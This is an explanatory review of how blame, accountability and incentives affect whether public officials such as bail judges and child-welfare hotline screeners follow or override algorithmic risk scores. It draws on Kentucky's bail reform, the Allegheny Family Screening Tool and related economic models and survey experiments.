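# How incentives and accountability shape public agencies' use of algorithmic decision tools

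## Frontline staff, algorithmic tools and the people they answer to

An algorithmic decision tool is software that turns data about a person or a case into a score, a category or a recommendation for an official. Public agencies use these tools when deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate, whom to hold in jail before trial, which jobseekers to support and where to send police patrols. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which every US state used at least one somewhere in its criminal justice system.

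Frontline staff are the officials who decide individual cases, such as hotline screeners, caseworkers, probation officers, police officers and bail judges. They usually make the final decision and are usually allowed to disagree with the tool. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, or from the action its score requires, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override. Human oversight depends on the power to override, because oversight means that a person can check and change what a tool proposes. Whether officials use that power depends partly on how much time and paperwork disagreeing takes, and on whether it exposes them to blame or hurts their standing with supervisors.

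### Points for a bail judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may go home before trial. These often include money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out of jail. Pretrial risk assessment is meant to inform the judge's decision. Kentucky has used some form of it since 1976, and *Who decides* (McKay 2025) reprints the version in force from March 2011 to mid-2013. It has twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, and anyone can score it by hand. A new charge while an earlier case is pending adds 7 points, by far the most of any item. A total of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

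A man arrested while an earlier case is still open gets 7 points. If he has misdemeanor convictions (2 points), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2), his total is 13, which is moderate risk. If he also cannot show a sufficient means of support, he gets one more point and is classed as high risk.

In the procedure that Albright describes, a pretrial services officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant and adds up the points. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phones a judge, describes the defendant and the alleged incident, and may pass on the risk level, but not the number of points. The judge decides within a few minutes. Defendants with 6 and 13 points have the same risk level, so the judge can't tell their scores apart, while a defendant with 14 points has a different level.

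"Moderate" in this scheme is a prediction, the tool's estimate of how likely an outcome is (here, rearrest or a missed court date). A recommendation is the action that an agency or legislature attaches to a prediction, such as "release" or "investigate". Albright's paper depends on this distinction. The cut-off for a recommendation is a policy choice, even if it looks statistical. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14 points. It could have recommended this only for those below 2, and no defendant's score would have changed.

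The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, formally separates predictions from recommendations. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors used to make three predictions, which are whether a defendant will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offence. The first two predictions become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the formula for missed hearings. A pending charge, a prior conviction and a missed hearing more than two years ago add 1 point each, while one missed hearing within the past two years adds 2 and two or more add 4. The recommendation comes from a separate matrix, in which each locality matches scores to release conditions, so two counties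 can give the same defendant identical scores but opposite recommendations.

### A score from 1 to 20 for a child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) at its child maltreatment hotline since August 2016. State law lets the county choose whether to screen in a report (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation) when the report falls under general protective services, a category that made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017.

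The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained how the tool works in an April 2024 review of the research. Developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier referrals to child welfare. The current model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of harm to the child, but removal is an official decision and harm can occur without it. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

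*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a call screener and a supervisor handle each report to a child welfare office. When a teacher or relative calls, the screener takes down the allegation, searches the records, runs the tool and recommends screening the report in or out. The supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the tool's score, then either makes the decision or sends the report back for more facts. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

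The tool gives staff only a predictive score for some families and a recommendation, without the score, for others. When the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows the label "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects screen-in, which sends the report to investigation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, a "low-risk protocol" preselects screen-out. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the department's review, regularly do.

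### Discretion at the front desk

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of the frontline staff who are given such tools in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He applied the term "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room within the rules to decide cases by judgment. In his account, legislatures and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but a frontline worker still has to decide whether a particular person fits a category. His most extreme example is a prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence", meaning a dirty look.

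Lipsky also argued that these decisions, taken together, are the agency's policy. In Allegheny County, for example, the department reported that before the AFST, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. No manual prescribed those proportions, but in Lipsky's sense they were the policy that applied to families. A tool that shifts thousands of such decisions therefore changes policy, even if no statute changes.

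Caseloads also affect how frontline staff use algorithmic tools. Lipsky argues that street-level bureaucrats would like to treat people as individuals but end up processing them in bulk, using routines that make the volume bearable. A score can become another such routine or free time for judgment, depending a good deal on the office where it is used. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months studying four algorithms in daily use at a Midwestern child-welfare agency. They concluded that algorithms could support caseworkers' discretion where the agency's procedures fully backed their use, but could damage it where the agency relied on them too heavily to run its bureaucracy.

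### Who can ask for an explanation

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct. The forum can put questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Frontline staff have several forums at once:

- Supervisors, who read the file, decide on or approve the outcome, and write the appraisals.
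- Courts, which can reject the reasons that an official gives. In child welfare a judge has to order the removal of a child.
- Elected officials, who set budgets and can write recommendations into law. Some judges also face voters themselves.
- The press, which usually arrives after something has gone wrong.
- Colleagues who inherit the case, such as the investigator who receives a family that the hotline screened in. They fit the definition only loosely, since they cannot discipline anyone, but they can complain, and a screener has to go on working with them.

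People feel accountability pressure when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish them. They can feel it without any inquiry, as when a judge imagines a headline about her decision while the pretrial officer is still talking.

Forums also differ in what they judge. Suppose a judge releases a defendant and police arrest him again a week later. Under outcome accountability, where an official answers for how the case turned out, she has failed. Under process accountability, where she answers for how she reached the decision, she may have done nothing wrong, because she heard the risk level, weighed the charge and gave a reason. A score affects both kinds of judgment because it leaves a record that a forum can later compare with what the official did.

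Some mistakes, though, are easier to see than others. McKay points out that a bail judge's mistakes become visible only when a released defendant disappears or commits a crime. If the judge jails someone who would have come to court, nobody can observe the mistake. Similarly, at the hotline, an injured child whose case the county closed may become news, while a pointless investigation is mostly known to the family that went through it.

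### Three reasons to agree with a tool

Reliance means how far an official's decision follows the tool, whatever the reason. There are three possible reasons. Officials may have learned something about the case from the output or the records behind it. They may have learned nothing specific but trust the tool to be right more often than they are. Or they may still think the recommendation is wrong but follow it to avoid the burden of disagreeing.

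A simple model shows why one statistic cannot distinguish these reasons. Let *q* be the probability the official assigns, after seeing the output, to the recommendation being wrong. Let *V* be the value to the official of correcting a wrong recommendation, and *k* what the official loses by overriding. The official overrides when *q* × *V* is greater than *k*. Information and trust both lower *q*, in different ways, while pressure raises *k* without changing *q*.

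In three hypothetical hotline offices, the tool recommends investigating the same 100 reports. Going by the phone call alone, staff would investigate 70 and close 30. Of those 30, they are nearly sure about 10 (*q* = 0.9) and unsure about 20 (*q* = 0.5). For the other 70, *q* is 0.05. *V* is 10, and *k* is 6 because an override takes a form and a talk with the supervisor. Staff in every office override the 10 clear cases, because *qV* is 9, which is more than *k*. The offices differ in how staff see the 20 doubtful reports once the tool has run.

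| Office | Belief that the recommendation is wrong in the 20 doubtful cases | Agreement with the form (*k* = 6) | Agreement without the form (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.05, because staff read the records and found earlier injuries | 90% | 90% |
| Trust | 0.05, because the score is high | 90% | 90% |
| Cost | 0.5, as before | 90% | 70% |

A manager who sees only the 90 percent figure cannot tell which of these offices she runs. In the last office, a fifth of the investigations go ahead even though the staff who approved them think each has an even chance of being a mistake.

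Published figures leave the same gap. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) puts agreement with the automatic screen-in flags at 61 percent between December 2016 and November 2018. In its process evaluation, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), half of the call screeners surveyed were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Together, these figures don't establish that staff agreed with the flags because they trusted the tool, since staff were already screening in about three in four of the highest-risk reports before they had it. The groups of reports may not match, so the earlier rate doesn't prove that the AFST lowered agreement, but much of any agreement rate may be decisions that staff would have made anyway.

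Researchers can separate the reasons only when one changes and the others stay the same. The clearest case is a new rule with the score unchanged, such as scrapping the form in the example, or Kentucky's 2011 law, which attached a recommendation to an existing risk level. Agencies rarely change one thing at a time. When Allegheny County introduced a later version of its model, it also revised the surrounding policies. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that families were then 8 percentage points less likely to be accepted for services after a screened-in general protective services report. Acceptance also became less likely after child protective services reports, which the tool was not built for, so the policy changes may explain at least part of the drop.

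A change in scrutiny can provide similar evidence. If a supervisor starts to review every override, staff have more to lose by disagreeing with the tool, but the facts of their cases stay the same. A scandal is harder to interpret because it may also persuade officials that the danger is greater than they had thought, which changes *q* as well as *k*.

Neither test separates information from trust. A malfunction in the tool is most useful for that, because staff with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, should follow a wrong score as readily as a right one. In the AFST's first year, a glitch caused some reports to show incorrect scores. According to the department's review, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that screening decisions matched the scores that should have appeared better than the scores on the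 screen. This is good evidence against wholesale automation bias in that office at that time, but because the result is aggregate, it cannot rule out that individual screeners accepted the scores without checking them.

The most direct way to learn why staff follow a score is to sit beside them and ask what they would otherwise have done. Kawakami and colleagues, who did this in Allegheny County, treat organisational pressure as an influence on workers' reliance on the tool "independent of their trust in the technology itself". People do not always know or admit why they went along with a score, and an observer is one more person they have to explain themselves to. Still, a screener can tell an observer that she would have closed the case, which the county's database has no field to record.

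## How a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the official

In the hotline example, filling out the override form takes a screener the same effort whether she turns out to be right or wrong. But an official is blamed for a decision only if the case goes badly and someone notices, so the risk of blame depends on which mistakes other people can see.

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on two drug possession charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. As McKay recounts, the judge set bail at $7,500, he could not pay it, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can check whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if the judge had released him. If she had released him and he had robbed a shop the following week, anyone who read about it in the local paper could have judged her decision. That would have been a visible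 error, meaning a mistake that others can observe. Similarly, a lender who refuses a loan does not risk a visible error, because the rejected applicant never gets the chance to default.

This imbalance encourages even officials who estimate risk well to make harsh decisions. A judge can believe that nine out of ten similar defendants would behave if released, and still set money bail for all ten, because the public will hear only about the tenth. A more accurate prediction improves her estimate of the risk, but she alone is still responsible for the tenth defendant. A recommendation can change that if it makes somebody else partly responsible for the outcome.

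### The judge's calculation

Albright turns this idea into a model of one judge with two options. Money bail leads to detention only if the defendant doesn't pay, so its expected cost to the judge is the probability of detention multiplied by what it costs her to have someone detained. Release without money bail (which Albright calls lenient bail) rules out detention but leaves the risk of misconduct, meaning a rearrest or a missed hearing. Its expected cost is the probability of misconduct multiplied by what misconduct costs her after a lenient decision. She sets money bail when

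c(detention) / c(misconduct after leniency) < Pr(misconduct) / Pr(detention given money bail)

Both costs on the left are costs to the judge, and they may differ a lot from the costs to the defendant or the public. In the model, she also bears no cost if a defendant posts money bail and then offends, on the assumption that people will think she was right to be strict. This is a simplification, since people may also complain that the bail was too low. Detention must have some cost to her, perhaps a troubled conscience or complaints about a crowded jail, because otherwise she would set money bail for everyone.

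Suppose the judge's loss is 1 if a defendant is detained and 4 if a defendant commits misconduct after she is lenient. Suppose also that half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and that she thinks this defendant has a 15 percent risk of misconduct. The table shows her calculation before and after a lenient recommendation that reduces the loss for misconduct from 4 to 3.

| | No recommendation | Lenient recommendation |
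|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of money bail | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Expected cost of leniency | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Risk above which she sets money bail | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Decision at 15% risk | Money bail | Lenient bail |

The judge has the same information about the defendant in both columns. Her decision changes because the recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature if he offends. It changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds. A defendant with a 5 percent risk gets lenient bail either way, and one with a 30 percent risk gets money bail either way.

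The conventional view is that a tool influences officials by informing them. On that view, judges' decisions should not change when a legislature attaches a recommendation to a risk prediction they already have. But they could change if the recommendation alters the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

### Kentucky's natural experiment

Kentucky's House Bill 463 recommended lenient bail for defendants who scored below 14. It took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown sharply over a decade. The bill made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and pretrial officers continued to calculate scores the same way.

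Albright's data cover first bail decisions by district judges between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, when the scoring rules stayed fixed. She describes the dataset as about 131,000 cases, although her main regression lists 142,466. Among its other changes, the roughly 150-page bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people who came before a judge. Albright therefore left out the affected offences.

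The recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

One of Albright's two comparisons, a difference-in-differences design, tracks low-risk and moderate-risk cases against high-risk cases before and after the law. The high-risk cases stand in for what would have happened without a recommendation, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent, among the cases with a recommendation, with no similar rise among the high-risk cases. Because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011, Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The two groups moved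 together in those months, but diverging trends are hard to spot in so short a period.

Her other comparison is between defendants with 13 and 14 points, so it doesn't need the whole high-risk group to resemble everyone else. These defendants are close to each other in risk, but only those with 13 get the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below this line than just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the old gap from the new one (a difference-in-discontinuities design) leaves an effect of about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail in only 16 percent of cases with 14 points, so this is an increase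 of roughly 40 percent.

### Correcting for judges who had not used the risk level

The raw estimates behind both results fail to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Before June 2011, officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call, but the new law required them to include it. Some judges therefore began receiving the prediction and the recommendation at the same time.

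Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges used the risk labels before the law. Defendants on either side of that line had different labels, but neither group had a recommendation before the law and both had a recommendation of leniency after it. Any gap in their treatment should therefore come from the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who were new to the labels reacted to them as other judges did, then judges used the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

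The 6.2 points at the upper line therefore include the effect of the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Albright couldn't measure that label effect directly, but she could calculate its maximum. The old gap of 6.5 points included 80 percent of the label effect plus whatever the felony convictions added, so the full label effect is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

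This range is too narrow because it comes from point estimates and leaves out their statistical error. The pre-law figures are noisy, and the change from 7.9 to 9.9 isn't statistically significant. The 50 percent figure describes everyone with a low or moderate score, while the 30–40 percent range describes people near the cut-off, for whom the estimate was already about 40 percent before any correction. The gap between the two therefore overstates the correction. Albright's headline figure for these marginal cases has also fallen since the March 2024 version, which put it at 50 percent.

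A simpler check avoids most of this arithmetic. About 7 percent of the cases involved a misdemeanour arrest and a defendant with no risk points. A judge who already knows that a defendant has no convictions, pending cases or missed hearings learns very little from the label "low risk". Even so, lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in this group, from a base of 66 percent, an increase that new information seems unlikely to explain.

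Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that sentencing guidelines changed sentences even when the recommended sentence was miscalculated. But the judges presumably didn't know about the errors, so a wrong figure could have changed what they believed about the case as well as how much they feared the consequences of a mistake. In US immigration detention, Hausman (2024) found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, but the authorities changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

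### A large effect on bail and a small one on jail

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson had already studied the effect of the whole Kentucky law, including the compulsory use of risk levels, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, close to Albright's raw estimate, and that Stevenson found the effect wore off as judges went back to their earlier habits.

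Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac were more pessimistic in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society. They found little or no effect on incarceration from Kentucky's law or from reforms in Virginia. Judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

These findings are compatible with Albright's, because she measured the terms judges set, not who stayed in jail. If half of defendants pay their money bail, as in the example above, 15 fewer money bail decisions per hundred cases would keep only seven or eight people out of jail. In Kentucky, the pretrial officer also tells the court when a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, and the judge can then change the terms. So some defendants who avoided money bail because of the law would have gone home a day later anyway.

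The fading is harder to explain with the blame theory. If a statute protects a judge from blame, it should keep doing so as long as it is in force. Perhaps judges discovered that pointing to the legislature didn't help much when a released defendant offended. Or the new law may mainly have caught their attention, which then drifted. Albright's data can't show which explanation is right. They end about two years after the law took effect, just before Kentucky replaced its tool with the Public Safety Assessment, and her main estimates are averages over the whole period.

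### Was it blame?

There is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but much weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame, since Albright observed bail decisions and not blame. Court records don't show what judges were afraid of, or even what the officer said on the phone. Her direct support for the mechanism is anecdotal. She cites a news report that judges in New York City told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. That does sound like passing on the blame, but those judges had to follow the law they were describing, while Kentucky's judges could reject the recommendation.

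Albright's wording has varied on this point. In the 2024 version, she writes that recommendations give judges "reputational cover", and in the April 2025 version, that they reduce liability. The abstract on her Minneapolis Fed page refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions". This last phrase fits the evidence best, because several costs could have changed in June 2011.

One of them is the cost of departing from a default. Before the law, the judge had to choose between two options. Afterwards, lenient bail was the standard answer for most defendants unless she objected, and people often leave a standard answer in place out of habit or to save effort. This could matter a good deal to someone who decides in a few minutes over the phone. The misdemeanour defendants with no risk points give the idea some support. Judges had been setting money bail or ordering detention for a third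 of them, which looks more like routine than like fear of what these particular people would do. (A judge who dreads visible errors enough would also set money bail at very low risks, so this isn't decisive.)

If officials follow recommendations to avoid blame, they should follow them more often when the public is watching, whereas a default should have about the same effect at any time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) offers some evidence for blame. It found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. But those recommendations were harsh, and a judge may have different reasons for wanting a recommendation to back a lenient decision.

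Judges may also have read the law as a sign of what legislators wanted. A judge who learns that the legislature thinks the jails are too full may feel worse about detaining people, or expect more criticism for it. In the model, that raises the cost of detention and leaves the cost of misconduct unchanged. But the decision rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In the worked example, raising the cost of detention from 1 to 1.33 moves the threshold from 12.5 to 16.7 percent, the same shift that the cut in the cost of misconduct produced. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two changes by the size of the effect, however much Kentucky bail data they have.

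The rate of lenient bail for high-risk defendants barely moved. It should have risen too if judges were responding to a general message to jail fewer people, so this is some evidence against a broad shift toward leniency. It isn't evidence against a narrower message that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants should be released, which is what the statute said.

The remaining possible explanation is the duty to state a reason. To override the recommendation, a judge had only to say a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk". This takes little effort, but having to name a reason can make an official notice that she doesn't have one. If this explains the law's effect, the effect should have been largest where the defendant's record gave no reason for money bail. Among defendants with 0 points, judges had been refusing lenient bail in about 40 percent of cases, and the law reduced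 refusals by 14.8 percentage points, or more than a third. Among defendants with 13 points, it reduced refusals by 10.1 percentage points, or only about an eighth. This pattern is consistent with the effect of a duty to give reasons, but Albright's model would also predict it if defendants with clean records tend to be just above the judge's threshold and those with long records far above it.

The law doesn't seem to have made judges trust the tool more. If it had, they should have started to distinguish more sharply between low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The gap between those two groups grew by only 2 points, and Albright attributes that growth to judges who hadn't been hearing the labels before.

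The Kentucky result is best read as evidence that a recommendation can change an official's incentives, and blame is one plausible reason among several. A cleaner test would change one incentive at a time. For example, researchers could give two groups of judges the same recommendation and require only one group to explain its overrides.

### A penalty for being wrong against advice

In Albright's model, a judge faces a smaller penalty for mistakes that follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the reverse, an extra penalty for mistakes that an official makes by departing from one. They give two reasons for this penalty. The first is institutional, since a departure may trigger an audit or a backlash. The second comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and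 feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. If the recommended action becomes the reference point, a bad result after a departure feels like a loss, even if nobody else finds out. The model therefore applies whether the penalty comes from blame, from one version of the default effect, or from both.

In their notation, needlessly jailing a defendant costs the judge *c*<sub>I</sub> and wrongly releasing one costs *c*<sub>II</sub>. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at or below *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>). With costs of 1 and 4, that cut-off is 20 percent. (It differs from the cut-off in Albright's example because this judge jails people outright, and jailing counts as a cost only if the defendant would have behaved.) If the tool recommends jail, a wrongful release costs the judge an additional Δ, so the cut-off becomes *c*<sub>I</sub>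 / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ). If Δ is 5, it falls to 10 percent. The judge now jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 percent after taking into account all the information in the recommendation.

The penalty applies only when the official is wrong, so it has no effect on her if she is certain. It has the most effect in hard cases, where she would have doubts about either decision. As Δ grows, she departs from the recommendation only when she is sure. McLaughlin and Spiess count this as a loss because it wastes information only she has, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

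In one of the paper's examples, the judge and the tool each hold a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The judge sees her own number, and the tool recommends jail if its number is above one half. Jailing someone unnecessarily counts as a loss of 1, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear counts as a loss of 4. The average loss to the public is 0.40 when the judge decides alone and 0.20 when she uses the recommendation without any penalty. If the penalty is so large that she never releases anyone against advice, the loss is 0.225, so even extreme deference wastes only an eighth of the tool's benefit in this example.

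The net effect can be much worse when the tool's recommendations carry little information. Random recommendations would tell the judge nothing about the case, but she would still fear the penalty for overriding one and being wrong, so she would make worse decisions than if she had never seen them. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. Without the penalty, this couldn't happen to a judge who interprets the tool correctly, because she could ignore useless advice.

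They conclude that if officials are too reluctant to go against a recommendation to jail, the tool should generally make that recommendation less often than it would if officials felt no such reluctance. The tool can also display "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the official knows the risk is middling and can use her own judgment without a penalty. If the tool shows a score without an explicit recommendation, they suggest withholding some uninformative scores, because an official may treat a high score as advice even when no action is attached to it.

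McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty for mistaken overrides fits some tools better than others. When a hotline supervisor in Allegheny County overrides a preselected screen-in and the child is later hurt, the supervisor can be punished because the override is on record and the harm is visible. Kentucky's recommendation was for the riskier action, so in the model a judge who jails someone against it is penalized only if the defendant would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. An audit could count her departures from the recommendation but could not identify which were mistakes. Unless a private sense of loss influences judges, Albright's account, in which the recommendation reduces the penalty for visible errors, better explains why Kentucky's judges became more lenient.

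The two papers also make different assumptions about the official. In the main version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she weighs mistakes as the public would, apart from the penalty, so anything that moves her cut-off makes decisions worse. Albright's judge starts out too harsh from the legislature's point of view, because she answers for visible errors but not for needless detentions. If legislators think misconduct should count three times as much as detention, and she has been counting it four times as much, a lenient recommendation that lowers that weight from four to three brings her decisions into line with theirs. A recommendation to detain would make her decisions worse, because it would add a penalty to the mistake she already weighs too heavily.

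## Whether following the tool protects the official from blame and liability

Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results depends on judges expecting less blame when a released defendant offends if they followed a recommendation. This expectation would affect their bail decisions in the same way even if it were mistaken. Whether following a recommendation actually protects officials depends on who is judging them, because the public, managers and courts apply different standards.

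According to the legal scholar Harry Surden, many of his colleagues expect judges to find it safer to follow a risk score. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise number that she chose to disregard. If she had followed the score, she could have pointed to it herself. This argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that an official who makes a mistake by following a tool gets less blame than one who makes the same mistake without one. Albright's model depends on this claim. The second is that an official who makes the mistake against the tool's advice gets more blame, which is the institutional version of the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess model.

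### A judge, a drunk driver and the US public

Two survey experiments tested both claims on US adults. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both advised her. They recommended either probation, and she followed the advice, or prison, and she rejected it. Respondents rated how much she was to blame from 1 to 10.

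The first experiment, in 2021, combined 923 people who had passed attention checks with 1,842 from a second panel. The second, in March 2022, had 1,423 participants and left out the probation officer.

| The judge's decision, compared with releasing the driver without advice | Blame if Surden is right | Result in 2021 | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases him as the algorithm advised | Less | More, by 9% of the scale | No significant difference |
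| Releases him against the algorithm's advice | More | More, by 6% of the scale | No significant difference |

Agreeing with the algorithm therefore gave the judge no protection in either experiment. In 2021, disagreeing with it slightly increased the blame she received, but no more than agreeing did, and neither increase affected whether respondents would vote for her. When the algorithm had recommended probation, respondents put some blame on it without blaming the judge any less, whereas the idea of shifting blame assumes a fixed amount to share out. Advice from the probation officer protected her no better.

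The averages don't show how blame varied with trust in experts. In 2022, respondents with the most trust placed about a third more blame on a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice than those with the least trust did. Only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed her more than they would have blamed a judge without a tool. An official whose critics are mostly doctors and academics may therefore risk more blame for overriding a tool than one whose critics distrust experts.

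Some respondents seemed to blame the judge for agreeing with the tool because they thought she had handed over her job. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, but the extra blame was not statistically significant in that experiment, so there may have been none to explain.

These results count against the blame explanation for Kentucky, at least if judges there feared blame from ordinary newspaper readers, but they don't rule it out. Kentucky's judges could point to a law passed by an elected legislature, and people may forgive an official more readily for obeying a law than for obeying software. Respondents who spend a few minutes on an invented case are also milder critics than an opponent's campaign or a victim's family. And the survey covers only mistaken release, which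 is more visible than mistaken detention.

### Blame for the agency

Studies in other countries have examined how people judge the organisation instead of the individual, and their results differ. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens short accounts of administrative errors. Respondents blamed the government authorities less when AI had made the error, or had helped an official make it, than when a person had acted alone. In a pre-registered experiment reported in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) had 2,483 people in the Netherlands compare discrimination by a human official with discrimination by an algorithm. Participants held the public organisation just as responsible in both cases.

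The kind of failure may explain part of the difference between these findings, but not all of it. An error in processing a claim looks like an accident that a faulty machine could have caused, whereas discrimination breaks a duty that the agency owes to everyone, whatever equipment it uses. However, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, in which people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible. They saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision.

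So discrimination alone does not ensure that people hold an organisation responsible. It may matter that the Dutch study asked about a public body. A rejected applicant can try another employer, but someone the state treats unfairly has nowhere else to go and may think the state should have checked its tools. Dutch respondents had also lived through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and people who remember it are unlikely to excuse an agency because it relied on an algorithm.

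The two public-sector studies also use different words for what they measure. A citizen can hold an agency fully responsible for an error, expecting it to apologise and pay, and still blame it less because nobody meant any harm. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise the authorities in a survey. But that would lower blame in every version of the story, so it could explain a gap between human and machine errors only if respondents used AI as a polite way to excuse the government. No experiment has yet presented the same two failures to people in both countries, so choosing among these explanations is guesswork.

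In the Dutch research, respondents assigned more responsibility when the agency had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. A county that adopts the Public Safety Assessment, which a private foundation developed, might therefore get some protection that a county that built its own tool would not. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could leave a gap in accountability, because the agency still chooses its supplier and decides how to use the product.

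None of this shows what will happen to a hotline screener. Whether the public blames the county for a child's injury or excuses it, the county may still blame or discipline the screener who closed the report. Tao and colleagues found that people assigned more blame when they were given information about how deserving the victim was, and a sympathetic victim also makes an agency look for someone to hold to account.

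### What managers reward

Managers affect an official's daily life more than the public does, and the evidence about managers supports Surden more. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, some participants made decisions after seeing an AI recommendation, while others played managers and set the decision-makers' bonuses. Depending on the condition, managers could see all the recommendations, one of them or none. Managers paid less to people who had departed from the recommendation, even when doing so had led to a better result, according to *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a ResponseSource press release about the research.

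The release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty. It also claims that the experiment shows over-reliance "in many organisations", which a laboratory experiment cannot establish. A good result after departing from the tool's advice may be luck, so a manager who thinks the tool is usually right could reasonably prefer people who follow it. That preference is harder to defend if she can see that the decision-maker had better information than the tool.

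If supervisors in public agencies behave like this, the consequences are worse than in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where the penalty applies only to mistaken overrides and so never deters an official who is certain. The judge in the earlier example assigns a loss of 1 to a needless jailing and 4 to a wrongful release, so without any penalty she releases anyone whose risk is at most 20 percent. If she faces a penalty of 0.5 for every override of a recommendation to jail, right or wrong, the cut-off falls to 10 percent. If the penalty is more than 1, she never releases anyone against the tool's advice, even when her private information makes her certain that release is safe.

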